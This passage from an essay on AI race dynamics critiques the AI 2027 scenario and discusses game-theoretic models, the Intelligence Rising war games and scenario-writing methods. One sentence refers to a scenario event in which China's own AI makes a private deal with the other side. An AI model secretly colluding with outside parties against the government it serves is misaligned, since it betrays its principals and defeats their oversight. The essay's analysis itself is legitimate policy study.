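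In the race model of *Racing to the precipice*, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other, which is awkward for anyone who wants more openness. Fearon thought that private information could cause wars, which suggests that governments should share more of it. The two findings are compatible because one is about accidents in a race and the other is about miscalculation between armed states. A government has to worry about both, and it can't tell from either model which matters more.

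### What players do

People playing a losing government sometimes attack. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Katzke and Futerman cited these games as a warning against racing.

Four teams represent two governments and two technology companies. In each turn, which covers two years, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to fund. It can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then works out the results, often by rolling dice. The teams compete to reach AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, while building diplomatic, military and cyber power.

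According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the side in second place attacks in "quite a few games" to stop the leader from finishing. Players use nuclear weapons in a few games. In about a third of the most recent games, China invades Taiwan, mainly for its chip factories. Few games include an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, and when one does, somebody usually cheats. The published account gives no overall rate of conflict, and an exact count might be hard to reconstruct because the facilitators filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games.

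Even without an attack rate, the games are evidence against the easy peace that AI 2027 depicts in November 2027. Players in the General Secretary's position attacked often enough for the facilitators to list it as a recurring pattern. Running the games also made the facilitators more worried about a direct military conflict over AI.

There are several reasons not to treat the games as a forecast. As in AI 2027's own exercises, the players had nothing at stake. Many of the attacks came in the final minutes, and knowing when the game would end may have encouraged war, as it did in Chupilkin's experiment. Most participants came from Europe and North America, so few had any special knowledge of how Chinese leaders think. The facilitators designed the game, decided how attacks turned out and wrote the study, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias.

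The game also leaves out Russia and other nuclear powers. In early trials, teams without advanced AI had few useful moves and made little difference to the result. But a country with thousands of warheads has moves that do not require advanced AI, and a game about deterrence would have to include those moves.

The facilitators came to believe that a good outcome often depends on an agreement that protects each government's independence, whoever wins. A guarantee of this kind lowered China's limit in the calculation above. To stop the winner from breaking the agreement, they propose technical controls that both sides could inspect, which nobody has yet built.

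### The case for stories

A model with invented payoffs can make a guess look like a finding. Suppose fighting a war would subtract 0.15 from China's payoff and the other inputs are as before. An adviser who put p₁ at 0.26 would recommend war, while one who put it at 0.24 would recommend peace. Those estimates correspond to a 52% and a 48% chance that a strike works. No intelligence agency could measure so small a difference, so a government that trusted the formula could start a war because of an error it had no way to detect.

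The condition also allows China only two choices, to attack or to accept what America offers. In AI 2027, China can also steal American models, sabotage research, blockade Taiwan, appeal to other governments or propose a treaty. A model of two governments cannot represent the event that decides the slowdown ending, when China's own AI makes a private deal with the other side. A four-player model could represent that betrayal, but only if its builder had already thought of the possibility.

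The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains how stories can help find gaps in a policy proposal. Anyone with a proposal is asked to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. The AI Futures Project tried this with its own plan, which was for America and China to agree on a pause before either had AI that could write code better than the best people. While writing, the team noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and changed their policy priorities.

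The essay also quotes the writer Gwern on the goal of beating China to AGI. Gwern asks what America would do with a one-year lead, and whether it would hack Chinese projects, seek permission to bomb them, sell China access or simply enjoy the economic growth. A payoff table could obscure this question by giving winning a single value.

The essay's most useful question for a scenario writer is "Is the world in equilibrium?" In an equilibrium, every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If some actor is not, the writer should explain why, according to the essay. The essay proposes this test for policy plans, but it also suits forecasts. AI 2027's account of November 2027 does not clearly pass it.

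A reader objected that the test assumes rational governments, whereas Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls seemed to follow ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that it does not claim the real world is in equilibrium. It uses the question of equilibrium as a check, and an author can still rely on an irrational decision if there is a good argument that the leader would make it. Another reader pointed out that scenarios also contain unstated assumptions about who is allowed to decide and who can overrule them. Deterrence depends on such assumptions too, since a threat to retaliate requires someone with the authority to carry it out.

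The AI Futures Project acknowledges that stories can mislead in their own ways. A scenario follows one path and doesn't show which parts its author is sure of. Writing it in detail can make the author more confident without resolving the confused parts. Interrupting a story to say that something happens with a probability of 38% is also awkward.

AI 2027 already avoids that last difficulty for computing power and research speed by putting estimates in notes and supplements. A note on November 2027 could give ranges for the chance that a Chinese strike would work and for the risk of nuclear war, and explain why the General Secretary decides to wait. If some values in those ranges led to war, the note could include that result, and the scenario could add a branch for it.
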